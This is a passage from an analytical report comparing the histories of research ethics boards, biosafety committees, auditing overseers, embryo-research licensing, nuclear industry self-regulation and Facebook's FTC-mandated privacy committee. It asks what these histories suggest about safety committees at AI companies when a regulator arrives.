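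The share of clinical research on investigational drugs reviewed by independent boards rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, according to FDA data, though these boards made up only about 2% of the country's active boards. University boards still had the largest share in 2020 but fell behind in 2021, with 42%. FDA officials cautioned that the pandemic had disrupted research at hospitals and universities in 2020 and 2021, so some of the shift between those years may have been temporary.

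The market is also concentrated. In 2021, two private equity-backed firms, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the drug research reviewed by independent boards, or roughly 44% of all the drug research in the data. According to Babb, the largest commercial board charged $1,864 per study in 2018, plus $1,076 for each principal investigator and further fees for changes.

Rules that favour a single review have contributed to the same trend. A trial with forty sites used to need approval from up to forty boards, and each might ask for different changes. Since 2018, NIH has expected a single board to review most multi-site studies it funds. The revised Common Rule has imposed a similar requirement on most HHS-supported research involving several institutions since January 2020. The FDA proposed its own single-board rule in September 2022 but had not finalised it when GAO reported four months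 later. A university's board can serve as the single board, but several people told GAO that sponsors tend to choose independent boards because those boards have more experience of large trials.

Many institutions must still have their own review boards, which the regulator has not absorbed and which keep their full powers over the studies they review. But outside companies now do part of the boards' work, because the law requires a review without requiring the institution's own board to do it. In 2021, about 46% of accredited organisations with their own boards sent more than a tenth of their studies to outside boards. None of the five outcomes set out earlier quite describes this arrangement. AI companies may one day be able to send their reviews to private auditors in the same way.

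Most of the experts GAO consulted raised some version of the concern that a commercial board earns fees from the people whose research it judges. In an undercover test reported in 2009, GAO sent a proposal for an invented medical device to three independent boards. One approved it, and that board later closed. GAO also registered a fictitious board with the federal government, whose officials said they did not check whether registrations were factual.

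Local boards have their own conflicts of interest. In a 2015 survey of IRB members at academic institutions, a quarter of those who reported a conflict had voted on the study concerned. University boards also belong to institutions that want research grants. The six independent boards GAO interviewed had at least some formal barriers against conflicts, and five barred anyone involved in the company's business operations from sitting on the board.

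The table applies the four tests to the original NIH committee and to a typical university board at two later dates.

| Test | NIH hospital, 1950s | University board, 1981 | University board, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Yes, at one hospital | Yes, compulsory with federal research grants | Yes, but an outside board may do the review |
| Can it stop a study? | Yes, within its remit | Yes, and officials can't override a refusal | Yes, for the studies it keeps |
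| Does it see the facts in time? | Before the study starts | Before the study starts | Before the study starts, often after staff have had it revised |
| Does it have staff and independence? | Researchers judge colleagues | Volunteers, usually with one clerk and an outside member | Professional staff, still paid by the institution |

### Biosafety committees and the national committee above them

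In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, worked out terms for resuming them in February 1975, and NIH issued guidelines based on these ideas in June 1976. Institutions that wanted NIH money for such work had to set up a biohazards committee, which a 1978 revision renamed the institutional biosafety committee.

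Congress debated several bills on the subject in 1977 but passed none, so the guidelines have remained a condition of funding. NIH can suspend or withdraw grants, but it cannot fine anyone. A company with no NIH money can treat the guidelines as voluntary unless a local law or a contract requires compliance. NIH is therefore not a public regulator by the definition used here.

At first NIH made most of the important decisions itself, and the local committees mainly vouched for a laboratory's facilities, procedures and training. The 1978 revision required at least two members, and at least a fifth of the committee, to represent the surrounding community and have no other connection with the institution. The local committees gained authority over the next few years because NIH stepped back. As fears about the technique faded, it exempted many experiments and left the committees to approve most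 of the others.

A biosafety committee's authority now varies with the risk of the experiment. Some experiments need the committee's approval before they start, including most gene transfer into human patients. Others can begin as soon as the researcher notifies the committee, so it can object only after the work is under way. Much routine work is exempt from the guidelines.

Outsiders had difficulty finding out whether the committees met, even though institutions were supposed to release minutes on request. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred institutions for theirs. It reported that many sent nothing or sent minutes with little in them, and that some committees seemed hardly to meet. A committee with no record of a meeting fails the easiest of the four tests, although the Sunshine Project was not a neutral auditor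 and a laboratory can be safe even if its committee keeps bad minutes.

Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post the minutes of new meetings online. This will make dormant committees much easier to spot. It may also make the minutes blander, for the same reason that the drug companies Braithwaite studied did not want inspectors to read their internal reports. NIH also began a wider overhaul of its biosafety policy in 2025. One weakness of the guidelines is that they cover engineered genetic material, so a dangerous natural organism can fall outside them.

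In 1976, a typical biosafety committee existed on paper, checked laboratories more than it judged experiments, and could consist entirely of insiders. By 2004 it could refuse some experiments and had to include two outsiders, but no one could assume that it met. Since 2025 the public has been able to check whether it does. The committee's access to information has changed less, because it still relies on researchers to describe their experiments. It also relies on the institution for staff, and a biosafety officer is required only for higher-risk or large-scale work.

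The national body above these committees did not keep its reviewing role. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which NIH created in 1974, debated new kinds of experiment in public and reviewed the first human gene therapy trials. The FDA already had legal power over those trials, so researchers faced two federal reviews. NIH removed the committee's power to approve individual trials in 1997, limited its reviews to exceptional cases in 2016, and ended them in 2019. It then renamed the committee and gave it a general role advising on emerging technologies.

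In practice the FDA took over the national committee's gene therapy work, while local committees still have to approve such trials. This fits the earlier distinction between bodies that cover a whole field and committees inside one institution, although the national committee belonged to the government rather than to industry. An FDA reviewer in Maryland can read the same trial application as a national committee, but is much less able to tell whether the laboratory's safety cabinet works.

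Commercial firms now compete even for the local task. WCG and Advarra, the two that dominate independent ethics review, also sell biosafety review to trial sites.

### Paperwork or a real veto?

Critics of IRBs say that ethical review became paperwork once the law required it. Social scientists raised a similar worry in June 1966, when NIH consulted a group of them about the requirement a few months after Stewart announced it. The sociologist Gresham Sykes reported their fear that a committee "might become a mere rubber stamp" and give the appearance of a solution without the substance.

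Inspection findings give this charge some support. When GAO read the serious letters that the FDA sent to boards after inspections between 2010 and 2021, the most common faults were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. According to Babb, inspectors concentrate on such things because the agencies have no authority to set ethical precedents. They mostly check whether a properly constituted board considered the right criteria and recorded doing so. A board can therefore satisfy them by following the procedure carefully, even when its judgement is poor.

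GAO found that neither the FDA nor OHRP had assessed how well IRBs protect human subjects, partly because nobody had a validated way to measure it. Several people GAO interviewed said that the main private accreditation scheme also concentrates on policies and documents. Its inspectors don't audit board meetings or decisions.

A well-documented review can also miss something important. Between 2004 and 2009, a trial at 22 American sites compared higher and lower oxygen levels for premature babies. In 2013, the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) concluded that the ethics board at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had approved consent forms that failed to describe all the reasonably foreseeable risks, including a possible higher risk of death in one group. Better records would not have settled the dispute, which was about the substance of the board's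 decision. OHRP then put its compliance action on hold while it worked out what "reasonably foreseeable" should mean, and the resulting guidance was still unfinished a decade later.

The case for the law is that it gave boards the power to block research, which research committees had generally lacked. Before 1966 no federal rule required anyone to approve the Brooklyn experiment in advance. After 1974 an investigator with federal money needed a board's permission, and boards sometimes refused it. In 1975 the board at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told a part-time assistant professor that he could not interview activists in Boston who were breaking the law to oppose school busing. The board argued that prosecutors might use the interviews against the activists.

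That refusal shows that the veto was more than a formality, but it doesn't clearly support the case for the boards. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the same university, was outraged that a board could block research on such an important public question, and he became a leading critic of the system. The power to stop research can protect the people being studied, but it can also suppress useful work, and a count of refusals would not distinguish between the two.

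Judging by the dates, the critics seem only partly right about the cause of the paperwork. The boards had a legal duty and a veto from 1974, but universities did not build large compliance offices until the late 1990s. Enforcement changed in between, when a small federal office started to punish institutions. In Babb's account, the office had 22 employees and was responsible for more than ten thousand boards in the United States and abroad. With so few staff, it could judge most boards only by their records. The paperwork seems to have resulted more from this kind of inspection than from the legal duty itself.

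Even rare enforcement can have such an effect. The FDA completed an average of 133 IRB inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and OHRP completed about seven. Only 4% of the FDA's inspections led to its most serious finding. Over those twelve years, the FDA restricted the work of eight boards, and OHRP restricted none. Universities still kept their compliance offices, presumably because losing federal money would be so expensive.

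Babb uses the expense to question whether the boards are mainly for show, as the theory of decoupling would suggest. Volunteer committees had already served as symbols of good conduct for decades, at much lower cost. She argues that universities were paying for the technical ability to follow complicated rules and produce reliable records quickly. This is a good reply to the idea that an IRB office does nothing. But the office may do a great deal of work and still add little to the safety of study participants, since the work she describes is largely aimed at satisfying auditors.

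When boards were voluntary, they may have spent more of their time on ethics and less on forms, but they failed to prevent the scandals that ended that era. On balance, the law strengthened the boards' authority, and a later style of enforcement diverted much of their effort into documentation. Whether study participants ended up safer is unknown.

### The limits of two case histories

How much harm research ethics boards have prevented is unknown, mainly because no comparable group of universities went without them. The 1974 regulations required boards at every institution that wanted research money from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which included nearly all the major American research universities.

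Critics had pointed out that survey research had very few documented abuses. Charles McCarthy, the official who steered the 1981 regulations through, replied that this was "due to the success of our policy". He had no evidence for this, and the small number of documented abuses was equally consistent with a policy that achieved nothing. A survey for a national commission in the 1970s found only three projects out of 2,039 in which a breach of confidentiality had harmed or embarrassed a subject. Readers can take this as proof either that boards work or that most studies never needed one.

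In Britain and France, a researcher planning a clinical trial typically applies through a national system, which assigns the proposal to a committee that the government coordinates. This is much closer to absorption than anything in the United States, and it shows that the American outcome was not inevitable. However, Britain and France also differ from the United States in their health services, courts and research funding, so a difference in how well they protect patients could have many causes.

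Within the United States, the histories also cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the growth in research. NIH's budget grew from $8 million in 1947 to more than $1 billion in 1966, and drug companies later greatly expanded their trials. Hospitals would probably have needed more formal review even without the rules, if only to satisfy their insurers and lawyers.

These cases are also a skewed sample. Historians write about IRBs because the boards became powerful and controversial. They have probably not written about a hospital committee that met for three years in the 1950s and then stopped. A fairer test would start with a list of every research committee that existed in 1960 and follow each one, including those that vanished. Even the registry of current boards leaves out most of the failures. GAO mentions two organisations that chose to dissolve their boards after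 inspections, but records almost nothing else about them.

Federal grant money also makes these histories hard to apply to AI companies. A university that refused to keep an IRB risked losing federal research funds that many of its laboratories depended on, so the government could insist on a committee without fining anyone. It had the same leverage over biosafety committees. OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their money from customers and investors, so a public regulator would need fines or control over releases to have the same hold over their committees.

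## Auditing, embryo research, nuclear power and Facebook's privacy committee

When the FDA took over the work of the national gene therapy committee, local biosafety committees kept theirs. If that pattern is common, a new AI regulator threatens the Frontier Model Forum more than it threatens a committee inside OpenAI. Four shorter histories, from auditing, British embryo research, nuclear power and Facebook, provide a rough test of whether it is. Their outcomes differed, and a new regulator was not always the cause.

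### The auditors' overseer closes itself

Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of its shareholders, although the company pays them. From 1977 the American accounting profession had its own programme for checking auditors. About 1,200 firms belonged, including nearly all those that audited public companies. Every three years, each firm had other accountants examine its quality controls. A five-member Public Oversight Board monitored the programme.

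The Board chose its own members and staff and set its own budget, but its money came from the audit firms' dues. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, asked the Board to review whether the largest firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients. In May 2000 the profession refused to pay for the reviews, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). The five largest firms then agreed to more limited reviews, but the Board never managed to carry those out either.

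The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, came under suspicion. On 17 January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, proposed a new private body to oversee auditors. He had discussed the plan with the profession but not with the Board, which had asked to take part. Three days later the Board voted unanimously to close.

Bowsher (2002), the Board's chairman, wrote to Pitt that his plan had no place for the Board. Pitt (2002) replied that this was "incorrect" and urged the Board to reconsider. But CFO reported that Pitt also thought the Board's $5.2 million in funding from the profession compromised its objectivity. Bowsher thought Pitt's plan would give the industry more influence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Chief Pushes Accounting Agenda* (2002).

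The Board closed on 1 May 2002. Its members feared they would mislead the public if they kept up the appearance of oversight when they could no longer oversee anything, and they compared themselves to an auditor who resigns from a client. Theories of decoupling make little allowance for members refusing to stay, even though a committee kept for show needs members who are willing to.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that July, creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which can investigate and discipline the firms that audit public companies. PBS (2002) reported that Senator Paul Sarbanes, who co-wrote the act, called for Pitt's resignation over the choice of the board's first chairman, William Webster. Webster resigned before the board had met.

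The PCAOB is formally a private non-profit corporation, but it is effectively a public regulator because the SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Its inspectors now check the firms that audit public companies, a job the firms used to do for one another. In 2003 it also adopted the profession's existing auditing standards as a starting point. The takeover was only partial, because the profession still writes the standards for audits of private companies.

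Some of the old Board's ideas outlasted it. In a parting white paper, it asked Congress for a regulator that would inspect the largest audit firms every year and be funded by fees from public companies. The PCAOB has both features. The old Board's staff kept working temporarily under an agreement with the profession because the PCAOB was not ready to take over until 2003.

The Public Oversight Board closed before the PCAOB existed, because of the prospect of a new overseer and the Board's exclusion from the talks about it. The dispute over the special reviews suggests that the Board was already marginalised in 2000, when the firms it oversaw could stop a review by declining to pay for it.

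### Audit committees get to choose the auditor

The same Act treated committees inside companies quite differently. An audit committee is a board committee that oversees a company's accounts and its dealings with the outside auditor. The New York Stock Exchange had required its listed American companies to have one since 1978. Enron's audit committee had an expert chair, a former dean of Stanford's business school.

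Before the Act, managers often picked the auditor in practice and the committee approved their choice. An auditor who upset the managers could lose the account, along with any consulting work. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other services.

Section 301 of the Act made the audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the outside auditor, and for settling the auditor's disputes with managers. Every member must be a director who takes no consulting or advisory fees from the company. The committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. It must also set up a way for employees to raise concerns about the accounts anonymously. Stock exchanges must refuse to list companies that don't comply.

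These committees clearly gained by the four tests set out earlier. They continued to exist, and they acquired a decision that managers could not overrule, a source of information independent of managers, and money for advisers. The history can't show whether their companies' accounts became more reliable, which is a statistical question.

It is less clear that the regulator was responsible. Congress created the PCAOB and strengthened audit committees in one statute, in reaction to the same scandals, so neither change caused the other. The Public Oversight Board had asked for both in a white paper. The PCAOB does not supervise audit committees, but it has helped them in a smaller way by requiring auditors to tell them about significant risks and disagreements with management, and by publishing inspection reports that committees can use to question their auditors.

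The PCAOB has since proved less secure than the committees. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and given its duties to the SEC. The provision failed in the Senate because the parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in that kind of bill. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July at the request of the SEC's new leadership, and the SEC named a new chair and several new members in January 2026.

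Abolishing the PCAOB would not have taken away audit committees' power to hire and fire auditors, because that power rests on stock exchange rules. A safety committee whose authority depends on a particular regulator could lose that authority if the regulator loses a political fight.

### Embryo research and an authority meant to be temporary

British doctors and scientists set up their own overseer because they wanted a public regulator. The theory of pre-emptive self-regulation predicts the opposite.

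The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. In 1984, a government inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that a statutory authority license fertility treatment and research on embryos. Parliament was slow to create one. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research, but the bill later ran out of time.

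A month after that vote, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority. AIM25, a catalogue of London archives, describes it as an interim measure. The Authority inspected clinics, issued guidelines and granted licences that had no legal force. The government was slow to embrace it. In April 1986, when an MP asked about the Authority's first annual report, a minister replied that his department had "noted [it] with interest", according to Hansard (1986), the record of parliamentary debates.

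In 1989 the Authority renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority, to hint to ministers that a permanent body should replace it. The UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* established the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which took over licensing in August 1991.

The most important thing the HFEA inherited from the voluntary body was the national system of licensing and inspecting each centre. The HFEA's *Code of Practice* describes the new authority's main task as licensing, audit and inspection. The voluntary guidelines had also followed Warnock's recommendation that nobody should keep a research embryo alive for more than 14 days. The Act turned that limit into law and made unlicensed work a crime, as RRM Academy's *Ethics and Policy* explains. Clinics, which had risked their reputation and perhaps their research grants by ignoring the voluntary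 body, now risked prosecution if they ignored the HFEA.

Some people carried over too, including Anne McLaren, a biologist who had sat on Warnock's inquiry and became one of the HFEA's early members. But the Act ended the profession's control by barring doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the new authority and keeping them in a minority among the other members.

Local ethics committees had been reviewing hospital research since the 1960s, and the voluntary body had expected each centre to put its work before one. The committees stayed in place under the HFEA. A research team still needed a committee's approval, but it also needed a licence, so the committee no longer had the final say.

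The handover was smoother than the one in American auditing, probably because nobody needed to defend the old body. Its founders had described it as temporary from the start and wanted Parliament to replace it. They feared a ban more than a regulator, and a working licensing system helped them argue that a ban was unnecessary. Their voluntary authority discouraged harsher legislation, as Maxwell and colleagues' model would suggest, but it also gave the eventual regulator a licensing system to build on.

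### Nuclear power and the industry's second inspector

The nuclear industry's own overseer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), has outlasted both of these bodies, but it never had to survive the arrival of a regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in 1975, taking over from an older federal agency. American utilities founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

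The NRC and INPO divide the work by purpose. The NRC issues licences, writes binding rules and can shut a plant. Its *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO notes that the NRC has this responsibility by statute, and provides for the two to exchange experience, information and data. The *Memorandum of Agreement* (2013) has much the same terms. INPO has no legal powers. About every two years, it sends a team of its own staff and people from other utilities to each plant to compare it with the best in the industry, not just the legal minimum.

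INPO also does work that would be wasteful for each utility to do alone. After Three Mile Island, utilities had to learn from one another's mishaps, and American plants were producing several thousand event reports a year. An early-1980s document in the NRC's files describes how INPO screened the reports centrally and passed on those that might matter to other plants. INPO accredits the utilities' training programmes too, and the NRC largely relies on that accreditation.

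Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why competitors would put up with this. After Three Mile Island, utility executives believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant in the country, so even well-run utilities had a direct interest in how the worst plants were run. INPO gives each plant a confidential grade, and chief executives hear at a private meeting how their plants compare with the others. The grades also affect a utility's insurance premiums.

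The best-known example of the limits of peer pressure is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the utility's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Managers could ignore INPO until the NRC acted, which is close to the prediction of DeMarzo and colleagues that self-policing becomes stricter when a government overseer can act more harshly.

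INPO's critics object to its secrecy. Retire Nine Mile One, a coalition opposed to a reactor in New York State, complained to Senator Alfonse D'Amato that the NRC had handed some of its safety monitoring to a body paid by the utilities. The coalition added that INPO did not have to share its findings with the NRC and did not let the public read its reports. The coalition was not neutral, but its complaint was reasonable. INPO argues that plant staff speak more freely when their words won't appear in a newspaper, which is the argument drug companies made about their quality assurance units.

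Nuclear plants' operating licences also typically required two layers of review. An on-site committee of senior plant staff examined changes to procedures and equipment, investigated violations and advised the plant manager. A separate group, usually drawn from elsewhere in the company and sometimes from outside it, reviewed safety for more senior executives.

These committees still exist, but most plants' licences no longer contain the detailed requirements for them. In 1995 the NRC told utilities that they could move those requirements into their quality assurance programmes. A utility needs the NRC's permission to amend its licence, but it can make some changes to a quality assurance programme on its own. The committees therefore have a slightly weaker legal basis, but they kept their job, and the NRC took over none of it. NRC inspectors work full-time at every plant and can read a committee's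 records and observe its work. Outsiders have no comparable way to judge an AI company's committee.

Even so, three layers of oversight did not prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, and the plant's own committees, INPO and the NRC had all missed it, though each saw some of the warning signs. This fits the earlier point that several overseers add little if they depend on the same information from the same managers.

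### The privacy committee Facebook had to create

Unlike most of these bodies, Facebook's committee was set up because a regulator ordered it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, settled a privacy case with Facebook in 2012. It later accused the company of breaking that settlement, partly by misleading users about how much of their data other companies' apps could see. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a much stricter order, which took effect in April 2020. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal because they thought it was too weak.

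The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Facebook's board to have an Independent Privacy Committee that meets at least four times a year. Every member must be an independent director who understands compliance programmes and privacy policies. Managers brief the committee each quarter on the company's privacy programme and any significant new risks.

The committee's main power is over appointments and removals. Facebook needs its approval to appoint the officers who run the privacy programme, and only a majority of the committee can remove them. The same is true of the assessor, an outside firm that examines the programme every two years, although the FTC must also approve the choice. The assessor meets the committee every quarter, and managers are absent for part of each meeting.

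Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, controlled most of the shareholder votes, so the FTC had to stop him from choosing friendly members. A separate nominating committee, also made up of independent directors, has the sole right to recommend who joins or leaves the privacy committee. Shareholders need two-thirds of the votes, more than Zuckerberg had, to remove a member for good-faith work on the committee, even if they give another reason as a pretext. FTC (2019), a statement by the commissioners who backed the deal, presented these rules as protection from the controlling shareholder.

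This protection has gaps. The nominating committee itself decides who counts as independent, and the two-thirds rule applies to removing a director but not to re-electing one.

The larger limitation is that the committee cannot stop a launch. The order requires Facebook to review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before release and record whether the reviewers approved it, but the committee has no vote in those reviews. Written reports on the reviews go to the chief executive and the assessor every quarter, so the committee will often hear about a product after people have started using it. OpenAI's SSC has more power over products because it can halt a release under the company's agreement with California, though its members are less well protected than those of Facebook's committee.

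### What the FTC alleged in 2023

In mid-2021 the assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, sent its first report to Michel Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, with a copy to the committee. The report covered the programme's first six months. Protiviti called the programme "logical and appropriately comprehensive" but found gaps and weaknesses and said that "substantial additional work is required", according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. Most of the details are redacted in the published version. Protti told the FTC that the order had been a "watershed moment", according to Swift (2021) in *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*.

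In May 2023 the FTC used this report against the company, by then called Meta. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025) summarises the allegations that Meta had failed to set up an effective privacy programme and had let some apps keep receiving data about people who had not used them for 90 days, after saying it would stop this. The FTC also alleged that Meta's Messenger Kids service had let children talk to contacts their parents had not approved. These findings were preliminary, and no court has ruled on whether they are true.

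The FTC proposed to bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. It also wanted to stop Meta from making money from minors' data. All three sitting commissioners voted to begin the case, though one, Alvaro Bedoya, published reservations, Courthouse News reported.

Meta's spokesman called the case a "political stunt", according to JD Supra (2023). In its formal reply, Meta (2024) argued that the FTC was judging a large programme on an assessment of its first six months, that the coding errors behind the other allegations dated from before the order, and that the FTC had pointed to no actual harm to users. It also argued that the FTC had no power to rewrite a negotiated settlement without Meta's consent, and counted more than 800 changes in the proposed new order.

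Some of this is ordinary legal defence, but the complaint about the assessment deserves attention. Meta argued that finding gaps in a programme does not show that it is ineffective, and that punishing companies for such findings would damage the FTC's later efforts. Coglianese and Lazer's example of a company that would refuse even a free study supports this. But a regulator that never acts on an assessor's findings gives the company little reason to fix the gaps. Six months does seem a short time to judge a programme of this size.

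The litigation has so far been mostly about who has authority over the order. A federal judge decided in 2023 that he had no jurisdiction to stop the FTC. An appeals court reversed him in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). The dispute continued into late 2026, when Meta's lawyer told a federal judge that only the judge's court could oversee the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

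None of this is a finding against the privacy committee, and the FTC's summary of its case does not accuse the members of anything. But the FTC's proposed remedy would give the power to delay Meta's products to the outside assessor rather than the committee the FTC had created three years earlier. State officials made a similar choice in August 2026, when Meta settled claims by 29 states that its products had harmed children. An independent auditor, picked by Meta and a committee of the states, will check whether the company keeps its promises, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* (2026). The auditor will be able to communicate directly with the states' attorneys general, according to Mondaq's *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation* (2026). A committee of directors reports to the rest of the board, which makes it less useful to an official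 who wants to know what the company is doing.

### Are only industry bodies replaced?

The table puts the bodies from all four histories side by side.

| Body | Inside a company or industry-wide | What the regulator took over | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Oversight Board | Industry-wide | Oversight of firms that audit public companies | Closed itself, then the PCAOB absorbed its task |
| Audit committees | Inside companies | Nothing | Strengthened by the Act that created the PCAOB |
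| Voluntary Licensing Authority | Profession-wide | Licensing and inspection | Absorbed, as its founders intended |
| Local ethics committees in embryo research | Local, usually tied to a hospital or health authority | The final decision on research | Kept, with a national licence required as well |
| INPO | Industry-wide | Nothing | Still works alongside the older NRC |
| Nuclear plants' safety review committees | Inside companies | Nothing | Kept, with most requirements moved out of the licence |
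| Facebook's privacy committee | Inside a company | Nothing | Created by the FTC's order |

On a simple count, the pattern holds for every body except INPO. The other two industry-wide bodies disappeared, and all four company or local committees remained.

The count is weaker evidence than it seems, because INPO, the plant committees and Facebook's committee did not exist before their regulators and so could not have been replaced when those regulators arrived. The other four bodies, from two fields, all fit the pattern, but the Voluntary Licensing Authority was always meant to be temporary, and the Public Oversight Board resigned. The sample is also skewed towards survivors, as it was with research ethics boards.

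INPO still helps explain why the others ended as they did. The HFEA and the PCAOB could do their predecessors' work with their own inspectors and with legal powers the old bodies lacked, so keeping both would have meant paying for the same work twice. The NRC would find it hard to do INPO's work, because a government inspector can order a plant to meet the rules but can't easily get a rival utility's best engineers to spend two weeks there explaining in confidence how to do better. A body's survival seems to depend more on whether the regulator can do the same work than on whether the body sits inside a company.

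The in-company committees were also mandatory. Stock exchanges required audit committees, nuclear plants' licences required theirs, and an FTC order required Facebook's. Many committees at AI companies were set up voluntarily, and the companies would be free to close them when a regulator arrived. None of these histories includes a committee in that position.

Companies that kept a committee usually did not give it a veto over their main business. An audit committee can dismiss the auditor but does not decide what the company sells. The on-site committees at nuclear plants advise the manager, and Facebook's directors hear about products in quarterly briefings. Of the committees described so far, mainly those that review research can block the work itself.

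## Statistical and field studies of required committees

Governments have often left internal committees in place and sometimes given them more power, but a committee can meet on schedule and keep good minutes without making anything safer. Researchers have tried to measure the results of safety committees in factories and on building sites, of companies' promises to regulate themselves, and of risk committees on the boards of American banks, but none of these studies covers an AI company.

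### Who sets up a committee in the first place

Companies with a committee may differ from companies without one in ways that also affect safety. Statisticians call this the selection problem.

Suppose there are 100 factories. Half are careful and have 4 injuries a year per 1,000 workers, while the careless half have 10. Safety committees have no effect on injuries, but 40 of the careful factories have one and only 10 of the careless factories do. The factories with committees average 5.2 injuries and the others average 8.8. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that committees prevent about 40% of injuries.

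The bias can also make an effective committee in a dangerous workplace look useless, or even harmful. Managers may set up a committee after a bad accident, and workers in dangerous jobs have more reason to demand one. Litwin (2000), in *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain*, found that unions "gravitate to accident-prone workplaces".

A legal mandate helps researchers because it forces committees on companies that would not have chosen them. If a law required all 100 factories to have a committee, the average would stay at 7 injuries, and the researcher would see that the committees had no effect.

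Legislators often require committees after a disaster, when companies are changing for other reasons too, so the improvement found in a simple before-and-after comparison can include changes that would have happened anyway. Studies of mandates also measure the effect only on companies that had been reluctant to form a committee, and these companies may run worse committees than willing ones do.

### Building sites that inspected themselves

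Joint safety committees, made up of workers and managers, are the closest parallel to a committee that employees of AI companies might elect. In California, some of these committees took over part of a regulator's job.

Before he wrote about INPO, Joseph Rees did field research on the Cooperative Compliance Program, which he describes in *Reforming the Workplace* (1988). The program was an arrangement between unions, managers and California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA. On a few large construction projects, a site committee took over routine inspection from the agency.

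The Los Angeles Times' *Relief From OSHA* describes one such committee, made up of two employees and two people from management. Barton, a participant, recalled that Cal/OSHA was then taking 17 days to respond to complaints, and that he had offered to be "on a problem in 17 minutes". The pilot project took two years to get permission and eventually covered seven sites and five companies.

Rees told the newspaper that the programme was "quite a success", but only contractors with exemplary safety records could take part. Low accident rates on those sites would therefore be weak evidence of the committees' effect, and seven sites are too few for a statistical test. The work also suited this kind of committee. A carpenter can see a missing guardrail and recognize the danger, while an employee on an AI committee might need weeks of test results to judge a model.

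Even so, the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that regulators only take work away from committees. The Los Angeles Times' *Safety at the Workplace* records that California later expanded it into a Cooperative Self-Inspection Program, which the Los Angeles Times (1989) was still describing at the end of the decade.

### Oregon's committees and the inspectors

Oregon made joint committees compulsory for most employers in 1991. Employers and employees have equal numbers of seats, and the employee members either volunteer or are elected by their colleagues, according to the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Rules for ORS 654.176; contents* (2015). Employers must pay them for their time and keep written records of each meeting for the state to inspect. On paper, these members have more protection than those of most of the corporate committees described so far.

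Weil (1999), in *Are Mandated Health and Safety Committees Substitutes for or Supplements to Labor Unions?*, compared safety inspection records from the two years before committees became mandatory with records from the two years after. Enforcement became considerably stronger in workplaces with a union and only slightly stronger in those without one. The law required the same committees in both groups, so the committees seem to have needed a union's support to make much difference.

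Weil's comparison is stronger than a simple before-and-after study. If Oregon had merely hired more inspectors or raised its fines, the change should have affected both union and non-union workplaces. The gap between them could still have another cause, such as the agency starting to concentrate on unionised industries. The more serious limitation is that Weil measured enforcement, and an inspection doesn't necessarily prevent an injury.

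His result also bears on Sagan's worry that two overseers may each leave the work to the other. Oregon's inspectors did not reduce their enforcement once employers had committees, and in union workplaces they increased it. Frontier AI companies are largely non-union, so they would be closer to the non-union workplaces, where the mandate changed little.

### Pennsylvania pays companies to have one

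Instead of requiring joint safety committees, Pennsylvania has since 1994 given companies a 5% discount on workers' compensation insurance, which covers injured employees, if they set up a committee that meets certain criteria. In *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, Liu, Burns and colleagues (2010) used state records from 1996 to 2006 to see whether the committees reduced injuries. The data covered 364,840 businesses, according to Ergoweb, a website about workplace ergonomics.

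The researchers used each company's recorded characteristics to estimate how likely it was to join the programme. They then compared participants with non-participants that had been about equally likely to join. Large companies and companies with high injury rates joined more often, so simply comparing all participants with all non-participants could have made the committees look worse than they were. This method can't correct for differences missing from the records, such as how much the owner cares about safety.

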